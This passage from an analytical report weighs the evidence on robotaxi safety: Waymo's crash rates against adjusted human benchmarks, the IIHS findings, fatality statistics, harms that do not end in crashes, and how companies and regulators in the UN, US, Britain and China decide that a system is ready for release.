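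| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's own rate varies between cities by less than a factor of two, while the human benchmark varies by more than a factor of three, so most of the difference between a 65 percent reduction and a 90 percent one comes from the human figures. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. This is stronger evidence of safety in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, than in Atlanta, where they would have had about two, with a 15 percent chance of none.

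### How the comparison works

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, including very minor ones. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such bumps, so Waymo bases its main comparison with them on injuries and airbag deployments. When NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for minor damage in June 2025, Waymo (2025) stopped comparing property damage but expected the change to have no effect on the other categories.

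Waymo counts a crash regardless of who caused it and records the worst injury to anyone involved. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes a July crash in which, according to Waymo, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Under the hub's rules, a crash like this counts in Waymo's figures. However, the hub leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records also leave out untouched vehicles. If a Waymo brakes abruptly and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the hub does not count the crash.

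The human figures come from police records, and they have to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes to be comparable with Waymo's. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo's fleet is like one of those drivers, so its rate should be compared with one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Critics who count crashes instead roughly halve the human rate. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

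NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo then divides its injury-crash benchmark by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks this way, so they are probably somewhat too low and therefore harder for Waymo to beat.

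Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. It divides each area into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by the miles its cars have driven there. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* cites a study of Waymo's early years in San Francisco. The first test areas had fewer human crashes than the county average, but once the commercial service opened, the benchmark for Waymo's routes was more than 30 percent above that average. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, because the public figures on human mileage are annual averages. The benchmark also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a comparison.

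*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, is the peer-reviewed basis for these results and covers 56.7 million miles. It divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The method follows the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist of good practices for such studies. These include accounting for differences between how driverless and human crashes are reported, comparing the same places and years, and giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The checklist's lead author, John Scanlon, also works for Waymo, so an outside analysis is worth more here than another paper from the company.

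### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, did such an analysis of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Its researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes went unreported. Only 159 met that test, even counting the doubtful cases.

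Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, but the judgements can be checked against police involvement. The federal data record it for 16 percent of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged not reportable, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 68 percent of the reportable ones. Those percentages add up to about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 crashes they counted, so they don't support the group's conclusion that it counted too many. If the same proportion holds for Waymo's driverless crashes, using police involvement instead would lower the reduction only from 68 to about 64 percent.

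The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. The IIHS study found a reduction of only 35 percent there for crashes of all kinds, and Waymo has warned that police in California record too few crashes without injuries. But the rates for injury crashes also differ. The human rate is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.6 is presumably due mainly to location, because the IIHS figure is an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. In Phoenix, the correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the difference.

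Without either adjustment, Waymo's rate of injury crashes to June 2026 is still lower than the IIHS figures for human drivers, by 58 percent in Phoenix, 47 percent in San Francisco, 50 percent in Los Angeles and 63 percent in Austin. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes but only injuries in police records for human drivers, and because it compares Waymo's driving on busy streets with human driving on quieter ones. The real reduction is very probably larger, but how much larger depends on adjustments that nobody can measure exactly.

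### Who hits whom

The reduction also varies greatly with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 12 | 68 | 82% |
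| Secondary crash | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| Rear-end | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction, and they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle hits the Waymo. Among two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS data, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Their rate of hitting another vehicle was 91 percent below the human rate, and their rate of being hit was 40 percent below it, though the confidence interval for the 40 percent figure just includes no difference.

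*Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) describes a typical crash. In August, a Waymo in Denver had stopped for a pedestrian when a car hit it from behind. Police cited the human driver for following too closely.

Federal crash data show no clear sign that driverless cars brake in ways that drivers behind them don't expect, although the data don't directly measure how hard a car braked. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes from all companies that report to NHTSA. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking could explain part of this difference by causing more driverless cars to be hit, in which case the cars would be less careful than the ratio suggests. But Jang found that driverless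 cars in rear-end crashes were standing still about as often as human-driven ones, 52 percent of the time against 65.

Jang compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so the method does not need mileage data. Jang also found unusually few single-vehicle crashes and few collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path. This agrees with Waymo's table but is only partly independent evidence, because Waymo accounted for 79 percent of the driverless crashes in the sample.

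### Empty cars and careful drivers

Robotaxis often drive empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo car. Six of those 31 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury.

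Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag figures are a good answer because they show the same 82 percent reduction as the injury figures. If the empty cars in the IIHS study had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. Applying the same increase to the hub's figures lowers the reduction in injury crashes from 82 to about 75 percent. This correction is needed to judge how well the car drives, but not to measure the benefit to the public, which includes having fewer people at risk.

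Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this point in its headline. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Its nearest substitute for a benchmark of such drivers is a comparison with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that study, which covered insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than the newest human-driven cars.

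Some people who drive newer cars drive drunk, so this doesn't settle whether Waymo is safer than careful drivers. To match Waymo's injury-crash rate, careful drivers would need a rate less than a fifth of the average on the same streets, including crashes that other people cause. Some may manage that, but they can't be identified from the benchmark data.

Robotaxis could also add traffic, and the effect on crashes depends on which trips they replace. At the hub's rates, 5.6 Waymo miles produce as many injury crashes as one average human mile, so a robotaxi that replaces a private car can drive a good deal further and still reduce the total. If the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a train, the trip replaces no human driving and adds a little risk. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent before crashes increased, but that threshold is wrong because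 it doesn't account for which trips are replaced.

### What can the miles say about deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The count of three serious-injury crashes includes any fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes that Waymo has classified this way were fatal. At least one crash involving a Waymo was fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of vehicles waiting at a junction, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

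In the IIHS study, human drivers in the same urban areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles from 2021 to 2024, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles partly because a fatal crash often involves two or more vehicles, each counted separately. Waymo had no fatal crash in the study's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have a 33 percent chance of having none over the same distance.

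Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about six. The conclusion depends on how many of Waymo's three crashes were fatal:

| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance that human drivers would have had so few |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 15% |

The fleet's rate would be below the human rate of 2.2 with one fatal crash on record, but not with two or three. The human rate is also only a rough comparison, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, and slow streets have fewer deaths.

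Waymo's total is almost the same as the 272 million miles that the rule of three requires at the 2025 death rate, but that calculation assumes no deaths. The reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since most of what prevents a serious injury also prevents a death, but it does not measure the death rate directly. Careful driving by the Waymo would not have prevented the San Francisco crash, because the car was standing still.

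### Dangers that rarely end in a crash

Austin's school district counted 19 cases in the autumn of 2025 in which Waymo's cars illegally passed a stopped school bus. The law protects children, but breaking it usually injures nobody and leads to no crash report. The hub shows nothing unusual for Austin, where Waymo's injury-crash rate is 84 percent below the benchmark. Cameras on the school buses revealed the violations, which led to the 2025 recall.

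Even if such a fault caused crashes, it would barely change the average. Suppose human drivers would have caused one of the benchmark's 1,024 injury crashes by passing a school bus, and Waymo's cars, being ten times as dangerous in that situation, would have caused ten. Waymo's total would rise from 183 to 193, and the overall reduction would fall from 82 to 81 percent. That change would probably go unnoticed, although children around school buses would face ten times the risk from these cars that they face from human drivers. All the cars run the same software, so they would keep making the same mistake until an update fixed it.

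A Waymo hit a girl near her school in Santa Monica in January 2026. She reported minor injuries, so under the hub's rules her case is one of the seven pedestrian crashes, compared with 93 for human drivers. That difference is good news for pedestrians in general, but it doesn't show whether the car was cautious enough near a school, which is NHTSA's question. Seven crashes are too few to compare school zones with other streets, and neither Waymo nor the public data give the miles driven near schools. To answer that question, investigators have to reconstruct the crash, as the NTSB is doing.

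Crash rates leave out harms that happen without a crash. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. If a patient dies because an ambulance came late, no crash rate includes the death. Companies rarely have to report such delays to the federal government, and Waymo did not have to report most of the junctions its cars blocked during San Francisco's blackout. Waymo points out that its data include crashes in which someone hits a stopped Waymo, but those crashes are only part of the harm that stopped cars can cause.

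### New cities, freeways, snow and hardware

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo does not yet operate. The hub has results for five areas, but Waymo said in July 2026 that the public could use its cars in more than ten cities and that it was preparing to remove the human driver in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa.

Waymo's similar rates in those five cities are some evidence that its driving carries over to another sunny American city. The company can also check this fairly quickly for injuries. At Austin's benchmark, a fleet needs only about a million miles without an injury crash to show that it has a lower rate than human drivers. For serious injuries, it needs 18 million miles without such a crash, and until then the evidence has to come from the other cities.

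Expanding to freeways is a larger step. A car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, and stopping in the lane is far more dangerous on a freeway. Low injury rates on city streets provide little evidence about either danger. In August 2026, Waymo was about to start testing without a driver on freeways in Dallas, the last stage before it offers freeway rides to passengers there.

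The record includes almost no driving in snow, because the five areas, unlike Denver, get hardly any. Snow hides lane markings, interferes with lidar and lengthens braking distances. The record doesn't fully cover rain either. Only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on a wet road. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods.

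The hub also pools every version of the software and hardware since 2020. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each part, and that the newest miles dominate the total. Outsiders can check recent performance by subtracting the March figures from the June ones. The fleet had about 27 injury crashes in those three months, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. Chance could explain the improvement, but there is no sign that recent software is worse.

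New hardware can't be checked this way at first. Waymo is moving to the sixth generation of its system and to a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. In July, the Ioniq 5 was still driving with a specialist on board. As with a software update, miles driven by the earlier system count as evidence for the new car only as far as engineers can show that the new car is no worse.

### Tesla and other fleets

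Results from one company are even weaker evidence about another company's safety. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, on many of the same streets as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate there than Waymo's. Cruise stopped the service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

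In December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say how many of those miles had a human supervisor in the car, or whether the total includes testing before the paid service began. A supervisor who takes over in time prevents crashes that the software would have caused, so the crash rate over supervised miles measures the safety of the software and the supervisor together.

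Even 10 million unsupervised miles without a serious injury would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. At the Austin benchmark of 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about an 18 percent chance of driving that far without one. Crashes causing any injury are more common, so they allow a clearer comparison over the same distance. At Austin's benchmark of 3.25 per million miles, human drivers would have about 33 in 10 million miles, while a fleet as good as Waymo's would have five or six. Tesla has therefore probably driven far enough for a useful comparison of injury crashes, if enough of its miles were unsupervised, but it would have to publish its unsupervised miles by city to make one possible.

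US law requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA, but not mileage. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless fleets. In December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of no operator except Waymo that had released both crashes and miles in enough detail for research. Without crash counts and mileage on the same definitions, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the large Chinese fleets, such as Baidu's, are safer or less safe than Waymo's.

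## Who decides that a system is ready, and on what grounds?

A company has to decide whether to release a self-driving system before the system has its own driving record. Releasing a dangerous system hurts people who would otherwise have been safe, but holding back one that already drives better than humans means human drivers go on causing crashes it would have prevented.

Suppose a fleet would replace 100 million miles of human driving in the coming year. Human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on those streets, and the self-driving car would have 0.7 if it is good or 7 if it is bad. Over that distance, there would be 380 injury crashes if the company waits, and either 70 or 700 if it releases the car. Release therefore lowers the expected number of crashes if the company is at least 51 percent confident that the car is good.

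That threshold is far lower than the 95 percent confidence used in the statistical tests. Whether it is high enough depends on factors the calculation leaves out, including who gets hurt, how the public reacts, and how much the company could learn by starting with fewer cars.

### The cost of waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled the choice for a whole country. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In simplified form, the number of road deaths in a year is

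deaths = H × [(1 − s) + s × k]

H is the number of deaths there would be each year if humans did all the driving, s is the share of miles driven by self-driving cars, and k is the death rate of those cars divided by that of human drivers. If H is 40,000, s is 10 percent and k is 0.9, the cars save 400 lives a year.

Kalra and Groves varied how quickly the cars spread and improved. They found no case in which waiting led to fewer deaths over the long term, and some in which it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

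The result follows largely from the assumptions. A car that is slightly safer than human drivers saves some lives every year, and the model assumes that cars released early go on improving. Suppose the cars in the example stay 10 percent safer for ten years and then become 90 percent safer, whether or not anyone has used them. Early release then saves 4,000 lives in those ten years and loses none later.

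A public backlash could reverse the benefit of early release. If a notorious crash took every driverless car off the road for two years just after they had become 90 percent safer, 7,200 more people would die, which is more than early release had saved. Kalra and Groves acknowledged this risk but did not model it. The backlash in the one major case so far was milder. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later, but Waymo kept expanding.

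The model also counts only total deaths. In the example, the cars take over a tenth of the miles and kill 3,600 people a year on them, where human drivers would have killed 4,000. Some of those 3,600 would have survived with human drivers. They may be pedestrians who never agreed to share a street with the cars, while the company and its passengers gain most from early deployment.

I think the most serious difficulty is that nobody could tell when the cars had become 10 percent safer. Showing an improvement that small in the death rate would take about 22 billion miles, by the method in RAND's earlier study of test mileage. A regulator who adopted the 10 percent rule would in practice approve cars that might be somewhat better or somewhat worse than human drivers.

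### How Waymo decides

Waymo approves each new software release against twelve criteria. These include the soundness of the hardware and software, cybersecurity, predicted crash rates at different levels of severity, and performance in simulated emergencies compared with the attentive model driver. Others cover obedience to traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often cars get stuck and block traffic. A release that reduced crashes could therefore still be rejected because its cars blocked junctions more often.

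At Waymo, committees of senior staff from safety, engineering and product review the evidence and refer any questions they can't settle to a board of executives. All of these people work for the company. Waymo has published its criteria without the thresholds for meeting them, so outsiders can judge whether it considers the right subjects but not how strict it is.

Waymo predicts crash rates before a release, then compares the prediction with what happens on the road. Suppose it predicts 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the new release has eight in its first 5 million miles instead of the expected three. If the prediction were right, eight or more would occur only about 1 percent of the time, so the company would have good reason to stop and investigate.

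The same check is slow for the worst crashes. Waymo has recorded about 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To rule out a release with ten times that rate, the fleet would need to drive 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash. At its pace in the spring of 2026, that would take about eight weeks, and the company may have changed the software again by then.

### Aurora's trucks

Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, decides whether they are ready using a safety case with five main claims: that the lorry drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy company. Before it launched its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, Aurora regularly told investors what percentage of the safety case work it had finished.

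The percentage of a safety case that is complete measures progress but not safety, because a case that is 99 percent complete may still lack the most important evidence, such as proof that the lorry's own computer can deliver the braking command in time. Waymo's approach has a similar weakness if managers treat twelve passes as a score instead of asking what the criteria leave out.

Aurora declared its safety case complete and began driverless deliveries in April 2025. A few weeks later, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which makes the lorries, because they contained prototype parts. Aurora maintained that safety did not require this. A vehicle's manufacturer may therefore have a say in the release alongside the company that writes the driving software, even where no regulator has to approve it.

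### Starting with a few cars

A company can release its cars in stages. It can start with a small fleet in a limited area, usually with a specialist on board at first, and expand if the results are good.

Suppose the company is 90 percent confident that it has the good car from the first example rather than the bad one. It decides to expand only if the first million driverless miles bring no more than two injury crashes. The good car passes this test 97 percent of the time and the bad one 3 percent. A pass lowers the chance that the car is bad from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent.

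If each car drives 1,000 miles a week and the company needs four weeks to investigate the crashes and stop the service, the size of the first fleet makes a large difference:

| If the car is bad | 50 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Time to drive a million miles | 20 weeks | 1 week |
| Injury crashes in that distance | 7 | 7 |
| Further injury crashes during the investigation | 1.4 | 28 |

Gathering the evidence takes seven crashes in either case. The small fleet limits the harm done while the company interprets that evidence. A company that can detect a problem and stop its cars within a day can therefore expand faster at the same risk.

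The small fleet gathers evidence about serious injuries too slowly. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show a lower rate. Fifty cars would need five and a half years to drive that far, and 500 cars would need about seven months. The company has to expand before it has direct evidence about these crashes, relying in the meantime on data from injury crashes, near misses and simulation.

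A company that adds a new area should count its first miles there as a new test and start again with a few cars.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules with the same technical requirements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the session records, lists twelve votes for the regulation, including those of the United States, China and the European Union, and three abstentions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement and recognise each other's approvals.

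Neither set of rules changed national law that day. Because the United Nations sent out the treaty notice on 30 July, Regulation No. 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, later than UN News expected in June. Members of the 1998 agreement each start their own process for adopting all or part of the global regulation, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. A country that finds it cannot do so tells the forum why in writing.

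The rules require four main things of a manufacturer. It must run a safety management system, which sets out how it finds and controls risks throughout the life of the ADS and who is responsible for doing so. It must present a safety case. It must test the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that these test environments are credible. After release, it must monitor the cars and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. Cars must also have a device that records safety-related data.

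*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft from January 2026, quotes several driving requirements, including that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the ADS must try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. Both are qualitative, and Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements. In March, Japan's representative described the rules as relying more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

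The forum thus declined to say how many deaths or injuries per mile are acceptable. The EU's 2022 approval rules do include an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets this target, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. That is nearly three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A binding number would therefore still have required judgement, but it would have given everyone the same target.

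The rules use a competent and careful human driver as the standard, rather than a number. Under a July 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they define such a driver and how they compare the ADS with one, and no single method counts as better than the others. One company could use crash rates and another a simulated driver like Waymo's. Both might satisfy the rules, but their results would not be comparable.

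### Data, simulation and computing under the UN rules

Guidance that has not yet been adopted will largely determine how much evidence is enough. The working groups sent a guidance document to the forum's November 2026 session, and adoption is planned for March 2027. The document explains the requirements without adding new ones.

Under the draft guidance, assessors judging test coverage should consider the operating environment, the car's skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules together, since none of these is enough by itself. Test participants should resemble the people who will use the car, so a company should not test only on its own engineers. The tests should also reflect a broad range of other road users. GlobalAutoRegs shows that the negotiators were cautious about statistics. In one passage they encouraged manufacturers to explain their choice of participant numbers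 with calculations, but in another, on tests of how the car falls back to a safe state, they removed the references to user numbers and statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

Simulation results count only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible and states its limits. The approval authority can then run its own confirmatory tests, physical or virtual, inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. If the authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, it can check the manufacturer's reasoning but will probably repeat the simulator's errors. Laboratories do not need formal accreditation. If the ADS contributes to a collision during testing, the proposed guidance requires the manufacturer to analyse what caused it and show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

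The requirements for "failure situations" cover a failing computer. The car has to reach what the UN calls a mitigated risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. The rules contain no quantitative performance requirements, so they leave the manufacturer to set and defend a limit for latency. An assessor may never learn how the computer performs in a crowded street without asking.

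Several problems discussed earlier are on the list for a second phase of work, which is due to produce draft amendments by January 2029. Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce their decisions or find the cause of a crash. Britain has proposed considering what a car should do when remote help does not arrive, which was the problem in San Francisco's blackout. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain also found requirements with no matching assessment, and vice versa.

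In *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicles*, Greer, Griffor and Wollman (2019) reported that a workshop of more than 110 specialists left open how much retesting a neural network needs after new training. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating how companies manage AI, partly so that authorities would not have to approve each updated model again. This is practical, but authorities would then rely on companies' procedures to catch an update that makes the car worse.

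Monitoring after release should catch some of these mistakes. Crashes are rare, so the European Commission's experts have looked for earlier warning signs in recordings of ordinary American driving, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Measured by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash ranked as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 percent of the time. Such measures could show a worsening trend early, but they are based on human driving, and a computer may crash in situations that look safe by human standards.

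### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. Those standards cover parts such as brakes and mirrors, and none tests whether the software can drive. A company that installs its automated driving system in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals needs no federal approval for the software.

A car without such controls needs an exemption. NHTSA granted one to Amazon's Zoox on 30 July 2026, which lets the company charge for rides once it has state and local approval. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that NHTSA has also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox had not supplied detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, said there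 "really was no data behind the promises".

For most robotaxis, federal oversight begins after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described the agency as the "cop on the beat". This approach works best for faults that are discovered before they do much harm. School-bus cameras recorded Waymo's violations in Austin, but most other mistakes aren't monitored in this way.

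US states decide whether self-driving cars may use their roads. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment, and a different agency decides whether companies may charge passengers. California can also withdraw permits, as it did with Cruise. Texas required no permit for years, and its newer authorisation system relies heavily on companies' own statements. The same software can therefore face a much longer review in one state than in another.

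The US voted for the global regulation, but Sidley predicts that the country "almost certainly will not" copy it into American law. Federal standards must be specific and objective, but assessing a safety case requires judgement. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with planned chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and driverless deployment, and is taking comments until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority and aim to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

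### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver. If drunk, distracted and reckless drivers covered 10 percent of the miles and caused 40 percent of the injury crashes, the other drivers would have an injury crash rate a third below the average. A car 20 percent safer than the average driver would then fail the test.

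The government cannot simply look up the crash rate of careful drivers, so it will have to rely partly on comparing the system with a careful driver in particular situations, where experts can say how that driver would behave.

Under the Act, the government authorises vehicles, licenses companies that run driverless services, and continues to regulate both after deployment. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the UN rules to inform the technical approval and the Act to govern the rest. As of July 2026, much of the necessary secondary legislation had not yet been written.

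China has combined central approval with local trials. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the first two models with Level 3 automation for limited use, one on congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Driverless taxis operate under permits from individual cities. At a UN session in January 2026, China's representative said that a national regulation would build on the UN draft but add more detail. In June, China voted for the global regulation and said it was willing to implement it. More detailed rules would make approvals easier to compare, but companies could tune their cars to the prescribed tests.

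### Should someone outside the company have to agree?

One argument for independent assessment before release is that companies have an incentive to launch too early. A company that launches late loses customers and investors, while other people suffer much of the harm from an early launch. An outside assessor is also less prone to the confirmation bias that affects people who write their own safety case.

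Assessment before release also protects people, because it can reveal errors in a safety case before anyone is hurt. Under the American approach, the public learns of these errors through crashes and violations, though some would have been visible beforehand. In the Michigan group's simulated tests, for example, Autoware hit most pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

Opponents reply that few people outside the companies understand these systems well enough to judge them, and that an approval may give false assurance. The American aviation regulator left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Supporters can cite the same case as a reason for truly independent assessors.

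Delay is a more practical objection to outside review. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars were illegally passing more than one school bus a week in Austin. If every update had needed eight weeks of outside review, the cars could have illegally passed another ten or so buses before Waymo could release a correction. But Waymo's correction led to a new inquiry into whether it had worked, and an independent test on a closed road might have shown within a day whether it had. A sensible rule would let companies impose urgent restrictions at once, such as keeping cars away from school routes, but require more scrutiny before they lift them.

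Under the 1958 agreement, the quality of the assessment also depends on which authority does it. One country's approval counts in the others, so a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the most lenient authority. A British representative explained in January 2026 that the competence requirements apply only to the authority that grants the approval. The forum has set up a workshop to help countries apply the rules consistently. Industry groups are resisting a proposal that the same authority should issue both the certificate for a company's management system and the approval for its vehicles, because they fear having to obtain the same certificate two or three times.

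Britain has suggested assessing an ADS separately from the car, so that a supplier selling the same system to several car makers would need one audit instead of several. It warns in its paper that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Braking, sensor positions and cooling also differ between cars, so part of the assessment would have to be repeated in each one. For example, a computer that meets its processing deadlines in a large, well-cooled van may miss them in a small car on a hot day.
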